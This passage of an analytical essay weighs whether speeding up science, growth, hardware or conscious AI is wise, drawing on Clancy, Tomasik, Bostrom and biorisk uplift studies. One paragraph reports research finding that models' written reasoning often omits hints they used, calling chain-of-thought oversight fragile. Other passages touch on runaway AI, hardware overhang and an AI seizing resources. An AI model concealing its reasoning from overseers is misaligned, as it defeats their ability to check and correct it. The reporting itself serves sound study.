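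Clancy derived these ratios himself, because nobody in the tournament forecast them directly. He had to decide when the time of perils begins and how many people an average pandemic of each size would kill. He used the answers of up to 89 superforecasters but only 14 biosecurity experts. He warns that the forecasts vary so much from person to person that they are weak evidence that there is a time of perils at all. Still, he considers them the best available, and thinks that anyone who prefers other numbers should explain why.

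### When extinction enters the sum

A pandemic that killed everyone, or destroyed advanced civilisation, would also cost the world whatever was going to come afterwards. Clancy therefore subtracts a further term, which with his parameters is very close to

(yearly chance of extinction) × (value of the future after the present era)

He measures the value of the future in years of the world's present welfare, each equal to the wellbeing of eight billion people at today's incomes for twelve months. In the preferred version, with the experts' mortality estimate, his break-even figures imply that a year of science is worth about eight days of that welfare. The experts' forecasts imply about a 1 in 4,375 chance of extinction for each year in the time of perils. At that probability, the expected loss from putting 95 years of welfare at risk is also about eight days, so pausing science is better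 if the future is worth more than 95 years. In the simpler version, the threshold is 472 years.

With the superforecasters' estimate of 1 in 625,000, the threshold is about 19,000 years in the preferred version and 91,000 in the simpler one.

The future could easily be worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. Clancy cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. On that view, the risk of extinction matters a great deal on the experts' estimates but probably not much on the superforecasters'. Ordinary discounting doesn't remove the problem. If incomes keep growing at 1 per cent a year, a discount rate of 1.4 per cent makes the future worth 95 years of present welfare. The US government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis includes a long-run rate as low as 1.1 per cent, which would make the future worth even more. People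 who see even a tiny chance that humanity will settle the galaxy would reject faster science on the superforecasters' estimates too.

### Better science and racing through the danger

Clancy considers two ways in which speeding up science might reduce the danger it brings forward. One is that more effective scientific institutions might produce better defences, making each year in the time of perils less dangerous. He expected this to matter, but found that it hardly did. He starts by assuming that a year of progress lowers the new risks by 0.26 per cent, the same proportion by which it lowers ordinary mortality. With the experts' figures, this reduction raises the value of science by about 6 per cent if one ignores extinction.

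The yearly risk of extinction does not fall enough to make up for starting the time of perils earlier. In the model, this period ends only when the world enters a new era, which has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, so it lasts fifty years on average. Starting it a year early adds about 2 per cent to the total exposure, and the yearly risk would have to fall by about 2 per cent to offset this. A fall of 0.26 per cent only raises the experts' threshold from 95 years of present welfare to 111.

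The other possibility is that science eventually ends the danger. Faster progress would then shorten the time of perils, much as in the growth models where richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy points out that research moves towards what is killing people. Funding at the US National Institutes of Health roughly follows the number of deaths from each disease. Its institute for infectious diseases grew rapidly after AIDS appeared and again when officials began to fear bioterrorism, and about 5 per cent of academic papers published after May 2020 concerned covid-19. The forecasts also fit this idea. Even after Clancy removes the effect of transformative AI, the experts' estimate of the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic rises from 0.18 per cent in the 2020s to 0.41 per cent before 2050, then falls to 0.13 per cent.

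He admits he doesn't know how much of that fall the experts would credit to science. His historical examples also all involve diseases that left plenty of scientists alive to respond. He thinks a survivable engineered pandemic is much more likely than a fatal one and would serve as a warning. But a world that got no warning would gain little from scientists' ability to respond quickly.

### Clancy's own verdict

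Clancy thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right. One of his reasons is that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to see less risk. Among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while the fifth who predicted worst put it at 7 per cent. He takes this as a sign that the better predictors understood the opposing arguments better, though it may only show that people with common opinions find it easier to guess what others think.

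Clancy's suspicion that the experts are too gloomy in general is better supported. The third of participants who worried most about AI also gave a 0.14 per cent chance that asteroids, supervolcanoes and similar natural events would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third said 0.01 per cent. AI has no obvious connection with asteroids, so temperament probably explains some of the difference. Clancy finds it plausible that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes. He adds that superforecasters find out when they are wrong, but they get that feedback on ordinary events, which gives them little practice with chances of 1 in 625,000.

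If the experts are right after all, he sees an even chance that it is already too late for academic science to make a difference, because the dangerous knowledge has been published and only awaits AI that can help people use it. A pause would then delay only the benefits. He also sees an even chance that faster science would shorten the danger. Together these leave

25% × 50% × 50% ≈ 6%

as the probability that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

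He declines to multiply that 6 per cent by the size of the loss, because he distrusts models so far outside historical experience. As a rough estimate, a 6 per cent chance of a 1 in 4,375 risk is a risk of about 1 in 70,000. Averaged over both sets of forecasts, a year of science is worth about ten days of present welfare, so the loss outweighs the gain if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. Many people would value it that highly. But this calculation leaves out the equally likely case in which the experts are right and faster science reduces the risk of extinction, which might cancel the loss.

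Clancy advises treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and spending money on each. He compares this to cutting taxes to promote growth while subsidising renewable energy to limit climate change. He makes an exception for fields where the danger is unusually clear, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them.

### What has happened since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical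 Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Accuracy on the resolved questions did not correlate significantly with participants' views on long-term risk, so the results give Clancy no further reason to trust the superforecasters about extinction.

Their mistake about AI matters because Clancy expects AI to lower the barriers to making biological weapons. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about that possibility. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if large language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. An epidemic of that size would kill about one person in 80,000, so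 we can infer little about extinction from these estimates. If language models can multiply the risk by five, the time of perils in Clancy's argument is more likely, but academic biologists have less influence over when it starts.

It is still uncertain how much the models help in practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal experience worked without human guidance on tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to make a virus. All had the internet, and about half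 also had leading language models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone acting alone would have to find, and it tested beginners rather than trained biologists.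 The models date from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably more capable.

Most forecasters had expected the models to help more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 people. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of trial participants would succeed with the internet alone and 27 per cent with models. Superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40. This slightly supports Clancy's preference, though the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from models.

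Changes of that size would barely affect Clancy's calculation. If extinction is left out, science passes his test even on the experts' figures. If it is included, whether science as a whole passes depends mostly on whether the yearly chance of extinction is closer to 1 in 4,375 or 1 in 625,000. It will take a long time to learn this from experience. Even at the experts' higher rate, humanity would have about a 99 per cent chance of surviving fifty years in the time of perils, so surviving that long would be little evidence against their estimate.

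## Does a society grow wiser by waiting or by growing richer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speeding everything up is much stronger if social wisdom grows with wealth than if it grows with time. Tomasik had already raised this question in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He grants that growth does a lot for social wisdom. In his account, trade makes people more sympathetic to other nationalities and makes war less likely, while growth promotes democracy and gives people the stability to care about the longer term and reflect on important questions. But he suspects that these benefits depend on how much an economy produces, regardless of how quickly it reached that level.

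Although Tomasik thinks it uncontroversial that a richer world will be more reflective, he doesn't think this settles anything. He wants to know whether slow or fast growth gives the world more reflection "per unit of GDP". He means a comparison at a fixed point, not a ratio. For example, if two worlds have just become able to build general AI, one after a short boom and the other after a long period of slow growth, which has the better institutions and the better understanding of what it is doing?

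### Slow crystals and medieval engineers

Tomasik leans towards the slow world. He compares societies to crystals, which have fewer defects if they grow slowly. He adds that simulated annealing, a computer method of searching for good solutions, also works better if the program lowers its "temperature" gradually, so that it doesn't settle too early on a mediocre answer. In the same way, people who have longer to adapt to one level of power can improve conditions before they advance to the next.

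This is a good picture of why time at each level might matter. An atom in a bad position needs time to shift before the next layer buries it, and a bad law is easier to fix before an industry has grown up around it. But physics reliably moves the atoms towards a better arrangement, and no force improves societies as reliably. An Equitable Growth review of a book by the economist Benjamin Friedman uses the opposite image, comparing modern society to a bicycle that is stable only while its wheels keep turning, but neither image is evidence.

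Tomasik's other comparison, with medieval people on the verge of building general AI, is harder to dismiss. Few people would want a fourteenth-century court to decide what to do with it. But the centuries since have also made people much richer and given them printing, mass schooling and experience of elections. The example shows that something in that history mattered, but not that it was time itself. It also involves a gap of centuries, whereas slowing AI today would probably gain years, or at most a few decades.

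### The question as a formula

A simple formula separates time from wealth:

wisdom at the threshold = starting wisdom + *a* × years taken + *b* × doublings of wealth

Here *a* is the wisdom a society gains in a year at unchanged wealth, and *b* is the wisdom it gains from a doubling of wealth, however long that takes. Wisdom has no unit, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that *b* is 5 and that the world will be able to build general AI once its wealth has doubled. With continuous compounding, the doubling takes about 35 years at 2 per cent growth and about 17 years at 4 per cent.

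If *a* is 0.2, the world gains 11.9 points of wisdom by growing slowly and 8.5 by growing fast, so slow growth leaves it wiser. If *a* is −0.1, it gains 1.5 points by growing slowly and 3.3 by growing fast, so fast growth leaves it wiser. The doubling itself adds the same 5 points in both worlds, so which one ends up wiser depends only on the sign of *a*, not on the size of *b*. This is why Tomasik says that even if tolerance and cooperation rose faster in fast-growing economies, it wouldn't follow that people should push for faster growth.

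His conclusion depends on AI arriving at a particular level of wealth, but he also considers other possibilities. AI might instead arrive once the world's total output, added up over the years, reaches a certain amount. Carl Shulman also pointed out to him that AI progress may be only loosely tied to economic growth. In the extreme case, AI arrives on the same date whatever the economy does. The table gives the points gained in each case, with *b* still at 5.

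| AI arrives when | *a* = 0.2, growth 2% | *a* = 0.2, growth 4% | *a* = −0.1, growth 2% | *a* = −0.1, growth 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wealth has doubled | 11.9 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| the world has produced 50 times today's annual output | 11.9 | 13.4 | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 25 years have passed | 8.6 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 4.7 |

In the lower two rows, faster growth can be better even when *a* is positive, because the faster world is richer by the time AI arrives. In the middle row, with *a* at 0.2, this holds only if *b* is above about 2.5. In the bottom row, it holds for any positive *b*. So if AI arrives at a date that doesn't depend on growth, evidence about how wealth affects wisdom settles whether faster growth is better. That evidence is irrelevant if AI arrives at a fixed level of wealth.

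### What wealth brings

The best-known evidence that *b* is positive comes from the World Values Survey, which covers countries with almost 90 per cent of the world's population. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2010) draw on almost 400 surveys from this and similar projects. They argue that people who cannot take survival for granted put order, economic security and conformity first, while people who grow up secure care more about free choice, participation, trust and tolerance, which they call "self-expression values". The publics of nearly all rich countries have gradually moved towards these values. In their theory, people who hold them are more likely to want democracy and become better at getting it.

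Inglehart and Welzel do not claim to prove causation in this paper, and they describe several limits. Industrialisation can lead to fascism or communism as well as to democracy. Religious history has a lasting effect on values. Economic collapse can undo the changes, as it did during the Great Depression in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain.

Their explanation also implies a delay, because it depends on younger generations growing up in security. That gives slower growth an advantage even if *a* is zero. Suppose a rise in wealth affects wisdom only after twenty years. At 2 per cent growth, the world gains about 2 of the 5 points from the doubling before AI arrives. At 4 per cent it gains none of them, because the whole doubling takes 17 years. South Korea shows how long such a delay might be. *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (Friedman, 2006) reports that the country's incomes rose rapidly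 for about a quarter of a century from the early 1960s, and that its change from military dictatorship to democracy took about as long and lagged somewhat behind.

Critics doubt that *b* is positive at all, at least for democracy. Rich countries are much more democratic than poor ones, but Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, point out that something in countries' histories may explain both differences, as when the United States is compared with Colombia. They therefore asked whether a country becomes more democratic as it becomes richer, relative to the general trend. They found no such relationship between 1970 and 1995, or between 1900 and 2000. They also found none when they used either past savings rates or the incomes of trading partners to isolate the effect of income.

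Income and democracy do appear related over 500 years. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that income might have an effect that takes centuries, but they prefer the explanation that, at turning points such as European colonisation, some societies started on a path towards prosperity and democracy and others towards poverty and dictatorship. This divergence also weakens the lesson of the medieval example, since the same five centuries passed in all these societies.

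Economists still dispute the result. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to make the effect of income look insignificant, and that a small change to the method reveals a strong effect. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* reports significant effects that differ between former colonies and other countries. If that is right, no single value of *b* applies to the whole world.

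In *Democracy by demand?*, Dahlum and Knutsen challenge a different link in the argument, the claim that values lead to democracy. Between the early 1990s and the early 2000s, countries whose people moved towards self-expression values did not become more democratic than others. Taiwan and South Africa became much more democratic without such a change in values, while Russia had the change without becoming democratic. Dahlum and Knutsen found signs of the reverse effect, in which people learn tolerance and trust by living under democratic institutions. In 1959–60, about a decade after West Germany became a democracy, only 19 per cent of its people thought that most people can be trusted, compared with 45 per cent of Germans in 2013.

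West Germany had also become much richer by then, so the figures alone cannot separate the effects of wealth, institutions and time. But Dahlum and Knutsen also cite research on political elites in the two German states, who shared a pre-war history and culture. Those in the West increasingly accepted democratic values after years of experience with democracy, while those in communist East Germany did not. If people in the West grew wiser over time, it was because they learned from the institutions they lived under.

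### What growth itself brings

In *The Moral Case for Growth*, Friedman (2005) argues that tolerance, fairness and democracy depend largely on whether living standards are rising, and not just on how high they are. This does not fit neatly into the formula. He thinks people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their own past and with the people around them, and he assumes that doing well in one comparison makes the other less urgent. Only the comparison with the past can favor everyone at once. So when most people are living better than before, they mind less if others get ahead too.

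He supports this mainly with history. For example, he connects the anti-immigrant mood in the United States in the 1980s and early 1990s with two decades in which the typical family's income barely rose. He admits that it would be foolish to attribute every such shift to the economy. Wilkinson's review of Friedman's book, also titled *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, praises the book's scholarship but finds the theory fragile. Friedman's forecast for China has also done badly so far. He expected that if its living standards kept rising, it would move significantly towards liberal democracy "within our lifetimes". That could still happen, but twenty years later China is still among the least democratic countries in the world.

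If Friedman is right, *a* is zero or negative, because a year at unchanged wealth is a year of stagnation, when he expects societies to make little moral progress or to slip back. His argument is much weaker against moderate growth than against stagnation, so it doesn't clearly favour the fastest growth possible. A world growing at 4 per cent reaches the threshold in half the time that a world growing at 2 per cent does, so it comes out ahead only if each year of growth improves people more than twice as much, which is far from obvious. Over thirty years, even 2 per cent growth leaves people about 80 per cent richer than their parents were, which would probably be enough to give most of them a sense of getting ahead.

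He also means growth that most people share. Between 2000 and 2004, the American economy grew by 2.6 per cent a year, but the median income did not keep up with prices. Growth of that kind would bring the threshold closer without making people much more tolerant.

### What the years have brought

Tomasik is hopeful about waiting partly because violence has declined. If the trend continues, he would rather wait, so that the world is more peaceful when the powerful technology arrives. He concedes that growth may have caused some of the decline, and that part belongs to *b*. The trend is also weak evidence about the wars that matter most here, which are rare and enormous. If wars on the scale of the two world wars broke out at random once a century on average, a gap of at least eighty years would occur about 45 per cent of the time. Tomasik last updated his essay in 2015, before Russia's full-scale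 invasion of Ukraine.

Measures of democracy are more up to date. Acemoglu and colleagues include a separate term in their regressions for worldwide changes in democracy over time. They conclude that rising incomes probably did not cause the worldwide rise in democracy. This gives some support for a positive *a* in the twentieth century, although the world's wealth and technology were also changing throughout that period.

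Democracy has since declined. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses an index from 0 to 1 that combines free elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive, and relies heavily on the judgement of country experts. The average across countries is back at its 1995 level, 10 per cent below its 2012 peak, and the average weighted by population is back at its 1978 level. The report counts 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic and 18 that are becoming more democratic. Wealth does not guarantee safety from this decline, since six of the ten countries newly counted as becoming more autocratic are in Europe and North America, according to the V-Dem Institute, which publishes the report.

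Nord and colleagues also weight countries' democracy scores by the size of their economies. This comes closest to measuring wisdom per unit of wealth, because it shows how democratic governments are where most economic power lies. The weighted average peaked at 0.60 in 2000 and has since fallen by more than 36 per cent, to its lowest level in over fifty years. It can fall even if no country becomes less democratic, because an autocracy such as China comes to make up more of the world economy. That shift still matters for who will control a powerful new technology. The sharp drop in the latest year, however, was caused by the decline of democracy in the United States.

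Someone who argued in 2000 for delaying AI by 25 years, so that more democratic governments could handle it, would have been disappointed. The world also grew richer over those years, so something else must have outweighed any benefit from wealth. But democracy is only one part of social wisdom. Researchers know much more about the dangers of AI than they did in 2000, and they could have learned some of this even if the world had grown no richer. It is quite possible that *a* is positive for knowledge and negative for institutions, which would leave the total in doubt.

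### Waiting without stagnating

Tomasik accepts that conditions may get worse during a delay, such as through a new Cold War between the United States and China. He is optimistic mainly because he sees history as moving "almost" without interruption towards better understanding, institutions and norms. That argument is more convincing over five centuries than over fifteen years. A weapon delayed from 1925 to 1940 would have arrived when Hitler, not a democratic government, ruled Germany.

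Tomasik also says a friend told him that the investor Peter Thiel considers growth important for cooperation, because in a stagnating economy one person's gain tends to be another's loss. Friedman's theory could explain how growth has this effect. Tomasik answers the objection partly by arguing that a tighter budget might make Russia keener on disarmament, and that growth lets more countries afford to join an arms race. But he admits that a country short of money might also cut the "luxury" of risk analysis when developing new technology. He concludes that the overall effect of growth is unclear.

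A better answer is that delaying one technology need not stop growth. In the pessimistic case, where *a* is −0.1 and *b* is 5, the world loses 0.1 points if the whole economy stands still for a year. If only AI stands still and wealth grows by 2 per cent, rising wealth adds about 0.14 points, for a net gain of about 0.04. Even someone who accepts Friedman's view of stagnation could therefore favour delaying AI, as long as living standards kept rising. The argument is weaker the more of that growth would have come from AI.

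The cause of a slowdown also matters. Tomasik quotes a commenter on the forum LessWrong who points out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow economic growth but greatly speed up research on advanced military and dual-use technology. The dangerous technology would then arrive sooner despite the slower growth.

### When only some people slow down

The formula treats the world as a single society, but the wisdom of the people building AI may matter more than the average. Under what Tomasik calls "selective reflectiveness", average wisdom may rise while the least careful builders take the lead.

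An invented example shows how much of its lead a careful group can give up to make its AI safer. Suppose the group has a 60 per cent chance of building advanced AI before its rival. Its AI would turn out well 80 per cent of the time and the rival's 50 per cent, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 68 per cent. If the group could raise its 80 per cent to 90 by taking longer, the delay would improve the overall chance as long as the group still had more than a 45 per cent chance of being first. If the rival also slowed down and raised its 50 per cent to 60, the group would need only about a 27 per cent chance. But if the rival took less care in order to win, and its 50 per cent fell to 40, the group would need a 56 per cent chance, so the delay could lower its original 60 per cent by no more than four percentage points.

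Tomasik expects the rival to slow down too, at least in military technology. He argues that the United States usually sets the pace there, so if it slowed down, other countries would feel less pressure to keep up. He adds that China could reach America's level of humane concern within a few decades anyway.

Neither reply is very reassuring about AI. A country that is behind may slow down when the leader does, or it may see a chance to overtake, and Tomasik gives no evidence on which is more likely. A few decades is also a long time to wait if the race will be over sooner. He thinks it hardly matters which country leads, partly because most civilian technology soon spreads across borders. But he also expects AI to control the long-run future. If he is right about that, being first could matter far more with AI than with ordinary inventions, which would make one-sided restraint more dangerous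 than he allows.

He would prefer that people in all countries generally recognize the need to think about how they want to use future technology. That would solve the problem, but people would already need much of the wisdom that the delay is supposed to produce.

### Time used and time passed

The United States had four years between the destruction of Hiroshima and the first Soviet nuclear test. People learned a good deal about nuclear weapons in that time, but governments did not agree on the international control that many of the scientists wanted most.

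People who ask for a delay can tell the difference in advance only if they say what the delay is for. "More reflection" is too vague, because some happens in almost any four years. A better test is whether someone does something specific before the threshold that they would otherwise have done later or never. For example, researchers might find a reliable way to detect a dangerous flaw, and developers might then hold back a system found to have it. New laws are easier to count, but a law is a sign of wisdom only if it changes what developers do. Regulators may also learn little from waiting if nobody collects the evidence they need.

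The dangerous capability must also advance more slowly in the meantime. If researchers solve one safety problem in a year while developers create two, the world ends the year worse prepared. In Tomasik's hypothetical race, both teams gain from slowing down because they use the time to reach a compromise. A real delay would follow his plan if the rivals used it to negotiate a compromise and let in each other's inspectors. If they only built more slowly, each would still have the same reason to rush at the end.

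## Which technologies have been judged harmful to speed up, and do the reasons hold?

Tomasik suggests two technologies that could be delayed to allow more time to prepare: computer hardware and artificial consciousness. Faster chips are useful to almost everyone, so the case against them is indirect. The case against artificial consciousness is more direct, because the technology would itself create beings that a careless society might mistreat.

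### Earlier, more opaque and open to more people

Tomasik takes his reasons about hardware from chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Faster hardware could bring general AI sooner, favour opaque designs, make AI arrive more abruptly and let more groups compete to build it, while adding little to social wisdom. Bostrom tentatively concludes that faster progress in hardware is undesirable if one counts future generations as well as people now alive. He doubts that anyone can do much to change the pace, but thinks it worth knowing whether faster or slower is better in case someone finds a way.

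Hardware has clearly helped bring capable AI sooner. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or about 2.2 doublings a year. Most of that growth came from buying more chips, not from better ones. Epoch had earlier estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, or 0.4 doublings a year, so better chips account directly for less than a fifth of the growth. However, developers might have spent less if each chip had done less.

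Whether it is worse for superintelligence to arrive earlier depends on the other dangers people face in the meantime. Bostrom grants that a superintelligence would eliminate many other existential risks, so his verdict could change if those risks were very high. In *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's notes on the chapter, Kenzi Amodei objects that they may be higher than he supposes. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so some step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step, known as the Great Filter, is still ahead of us, something usually stops civilisations before they spread. Amodei argues that the cause probably isn't runaway AI, since an AI that colonised the galaxy would be as visible as a civilisation that did.

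One participant replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then never spread into space. We may also have already passed the step that few civilizations get through, perhaps the origin of life. The absence of visible alien civilizations is therefore weak evidence for hurrying.

Bostrom worries that cheap computing lets people build AI without understanding how it works, for example by using genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, test them and discard the failures. Tomasik doubts that such brute force is always worse. An emulation of a human brain would need enormous computing power but might be easier to control than an AI built from mathematical principles, and even minds evolved by genetic algorithms might resemble humans in important ways. But humans are often not very nice, as the reading group's notes point out, and Bostrom warns that trying to copy the brain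 might first produce an AI that uses some of the brain's methods without having human values.

Both men have turned out to be partly right. Developers made today's language models by adjusting billions of numbers to fit vast amounts of text, and they cannot simply read off how a model reaches its answers. But people wrote that text, and many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before answering, which gives overseers something to check.

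That record is incomplete. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time. For the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 the figure was about 39 per cent. Later that year researchers from several companies and institutes called written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for oversight, because further training could make it less readable. Slower progress in chips would have helped only if researchers had used the extra time to find a design that was easier to understand.

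The effect on competition is also mixed. Bostrom expects better hardware to reduce the advantage of large projects, which would be harmful if large projects are more careful. Nielsen observes that small teams with limited resources can often outperform a leading system a few years after its release. Epoch estimated that the best freely downloadable models lagged the best closed ones by about a year in 2024 and, using a different measure, by about three months in 2025. Cheaper chips are only part of the reason, because anyone who downloads a finished model avoids the cost of training it. The developer's decision to publish matters at least as much. Hardware progress has made it easier to follow the leaders, but training a leading model has become much more expensive, which keeps most groups from leading and favours those that can spend the most.

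Bostrom's claim that extra hardware would add little wisdom is the hardest to defend. He admits that his book might not have existed without the internet, which needed cheap personal computers, but he thought hardware was already good enough for most tools that help people communicate and deliberate. Amodei objects that people could have made the same mistake in almost any era. In the 1960s it probably seemed that the world had plenty of computing power and that more would do little for social progress. Language models now explain scientific papers to people who could not otherwise follow them, and they need far better hardware than Bostrom had in 2014. They may also spread errors, so their net effect on wisdom is uncertain, but we can no longer safely assume it is small.

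### Does holding back computing power store up a jump?

A *hardware overhang* is a stock of computing power larger than current software can use, so a software advance has a sudden effect. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the journal Think, describes a scenario in which computers keep improving while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. When somebody finds them, people could copy the new AIs across all the cheap hardware that has accumulated, and the AIs might soon outnumber humans.

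Suppose the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and that at some date a million dollars' worth could run one human-level AI if anyone knew how to write it. If the software arrives twenty years later, a million dollars will buy enough to run 1,024 copies.

Bostrom explains that faster hardware progress makes such a gap more likely because programmers spend less time exploring what each generation of chips can do. They are then more likely to find the crucial method well after the hardware first became sufficient. People would have less time to react, and it would be harder to contain an AI by limiting the hardware it can reach, because it would need fewer processors. He sees one possible advantage in an abrupt takeoff, which is that a single authority is more likely to end up in charge and could prevent conflicts between rival powers.

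A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, another of the reading group's discussions, objects that spare resources cannot explain a jump by themselves. If software gradually gets better at using them, it uses up the surplus gradually too, so a jump needs a separate explanation of why the ability to use them arrives all at once. The commenter considers the possibility that an AI that reaches human level might suddenly earn or steal the money for far more computers. That could transform a project run by nine men in a basement, but it would matter much less to a government project that already had all the computers it wanted.

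People also cite overhangs as a reason not to slow AI. They argue that if governments stopped large training runs, chips would pile up and progress would leap forward when the ban ended. Bostrom's argument is different, because he would have liked the chips themselves to improve more slowly. The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on what exactly is held back, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in a normal year the world's stock of AI chips triples and better algorithms double what each chip can achieve, and that a ban on large training runs lasts three years.

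| What happens during the ban | Growth in chips | Growth from algorithms | Possible jump afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only large training runs stop | 27 times | 8 times | 216 times |
| Companies also order fewer chips, so the stock grows by half each year | 3.4 times | 8 times | 27 times |
| The stock of chips stops growing | none | 8 times | 8 times |
| Research on algorithms stops too | none | none | none |

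Even in the top row, the world ends up no further ahead than it would have been without a ban, because it would have made the same 216-fold advance over the three years anyway. The danger is that people skip the intermediate systems, which might have revealed problems while they were still manageable. Developers would also need months to prepare and complete a much larger training run, so the jump would not be instantaneous even in the worst case.

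The second row is more realistic than the top one if AI companies buy most of the advanced chips, since few investors would pay for data centres that nobody is allowed to use fully. Chip orders and rental prices during a real restriction could help test this. Falling prices with steady production would indicate a growing stockpile, and cancelled orders a smaller one. For now, computing power looks scarce. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes demand from AI systems bidding up the price of computers, and links to an essay on why computing might become more than ten times as expensive. But scarcity doesn't rule out an overhang, because a company that found a far more efficient method could move chips to it from other work.

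If today's software could do much more on ten-year-old chips than anyone managed at the time, those chips had capacity that nobody knew how to use. Nielsen's remark about small teams suggests this has often been true. But people have mostly started using that capacity through a long series of improvements, as the commenter would predict. So overhangs probably exist most of the time, but the evidence that they cause sudden jumps is much weaker.

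### The case for waiting to build conscious software

Tomasik does not want to hurry artificial consciousness, partly because he wishes to wait for a more humane society and partly because he thinks work on it would speed up AI in general. The second reason looks weak today, because companies built very capable language models without first working out what consciousness is.

The case for waiting is stronger. A company can copy software at almost no cost, so if it created a program that could suffer, millions of copies might exist before the public had formed an opinion about them. By then many businesses might depend on them. Bostrom's book gives some idea of how much moral opinion can change. In medieval Europe, watching a political prisoner being tortured to death was respectable entertainment. Cat-burning was popular in sixteenth-century Paris, and slavery was still widespread in the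 American South 150 years before he wrote. He uses these examples to argue against basing an AI's goals permanently on present moral opinion, since people very likely still hold some gravely mistaken moral beliefs. The same reasoning applies to how people treat any new kind of being in their power.

But these changes took generations, and abolition needed campaigners as well as time. Many people now accept that farm animals suffer but still buy products from industrial farms. A delay of ten or twenty years might therefore improve theories of consciousness without making people much kinder.

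In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The terms would become more precise as understanding improved. His main fear is that researchers will create suffering on an enormous scale before they understand what suffering is. Because the moratorium includes research that "knowingly risks" creating consciousness, it would affect only a small academic field if ordinary language models have no chance of being conscious, but might cover most of the AI industry if they have a modest chance.

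By 2025 that question had become a practical one for companies. Anthropic began research on the possible welfare of its models and let some of them end persistently abusive conversations. Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed that organisations should try to build conscious AI only if this would do a lot to prevent mistreatment or clarify the risks, and only with effective safeguards. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, urged companies not to build AI that even seems conscious, arguing that people would campaign for the rights of systems that he thinks feel nothing. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation alone can produce consciousness, which he suspects depends on being alive.

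Suleyman and Metzinger both want companies to hold back, but Suleyman fears misplaced sympathy and Metzinger fears suffering that nobody notices. Butlin and Lappas would allow some experiments because a ban would also stop people from learning which fear is justified.

Steve Grand, a programmer known for the artificial-life game *Creatures*, has tried to build artificial minds, and Tomasik quotes his defence of this work at length. Grand wants to find out "what it means to have an imagination" by making something that has one, however rudimentary. He says his creatures are incredibly simple by natural standards, and he hopes they will lead people to ask questions about life and consciousness that prejudice keeps them from asking about animals.

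Grand's appeal to simplicity is only partly reassuring, because creatures too simple to feel anything are harmless but also reveal little about feeling. As his creatures come closer to answering his question, he can rely less on their simplicity. He might still learn what an imagination is useful for without creating any experience, and that seems reasonable to study. Tomasik's reply deals mainly with the hope of provoking discussion. He thinks people should promote that discussion through philosophy, since philosophers already have enough technical work on artificial consciousness to discuss.

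### Building a danger so that people will prepare for it

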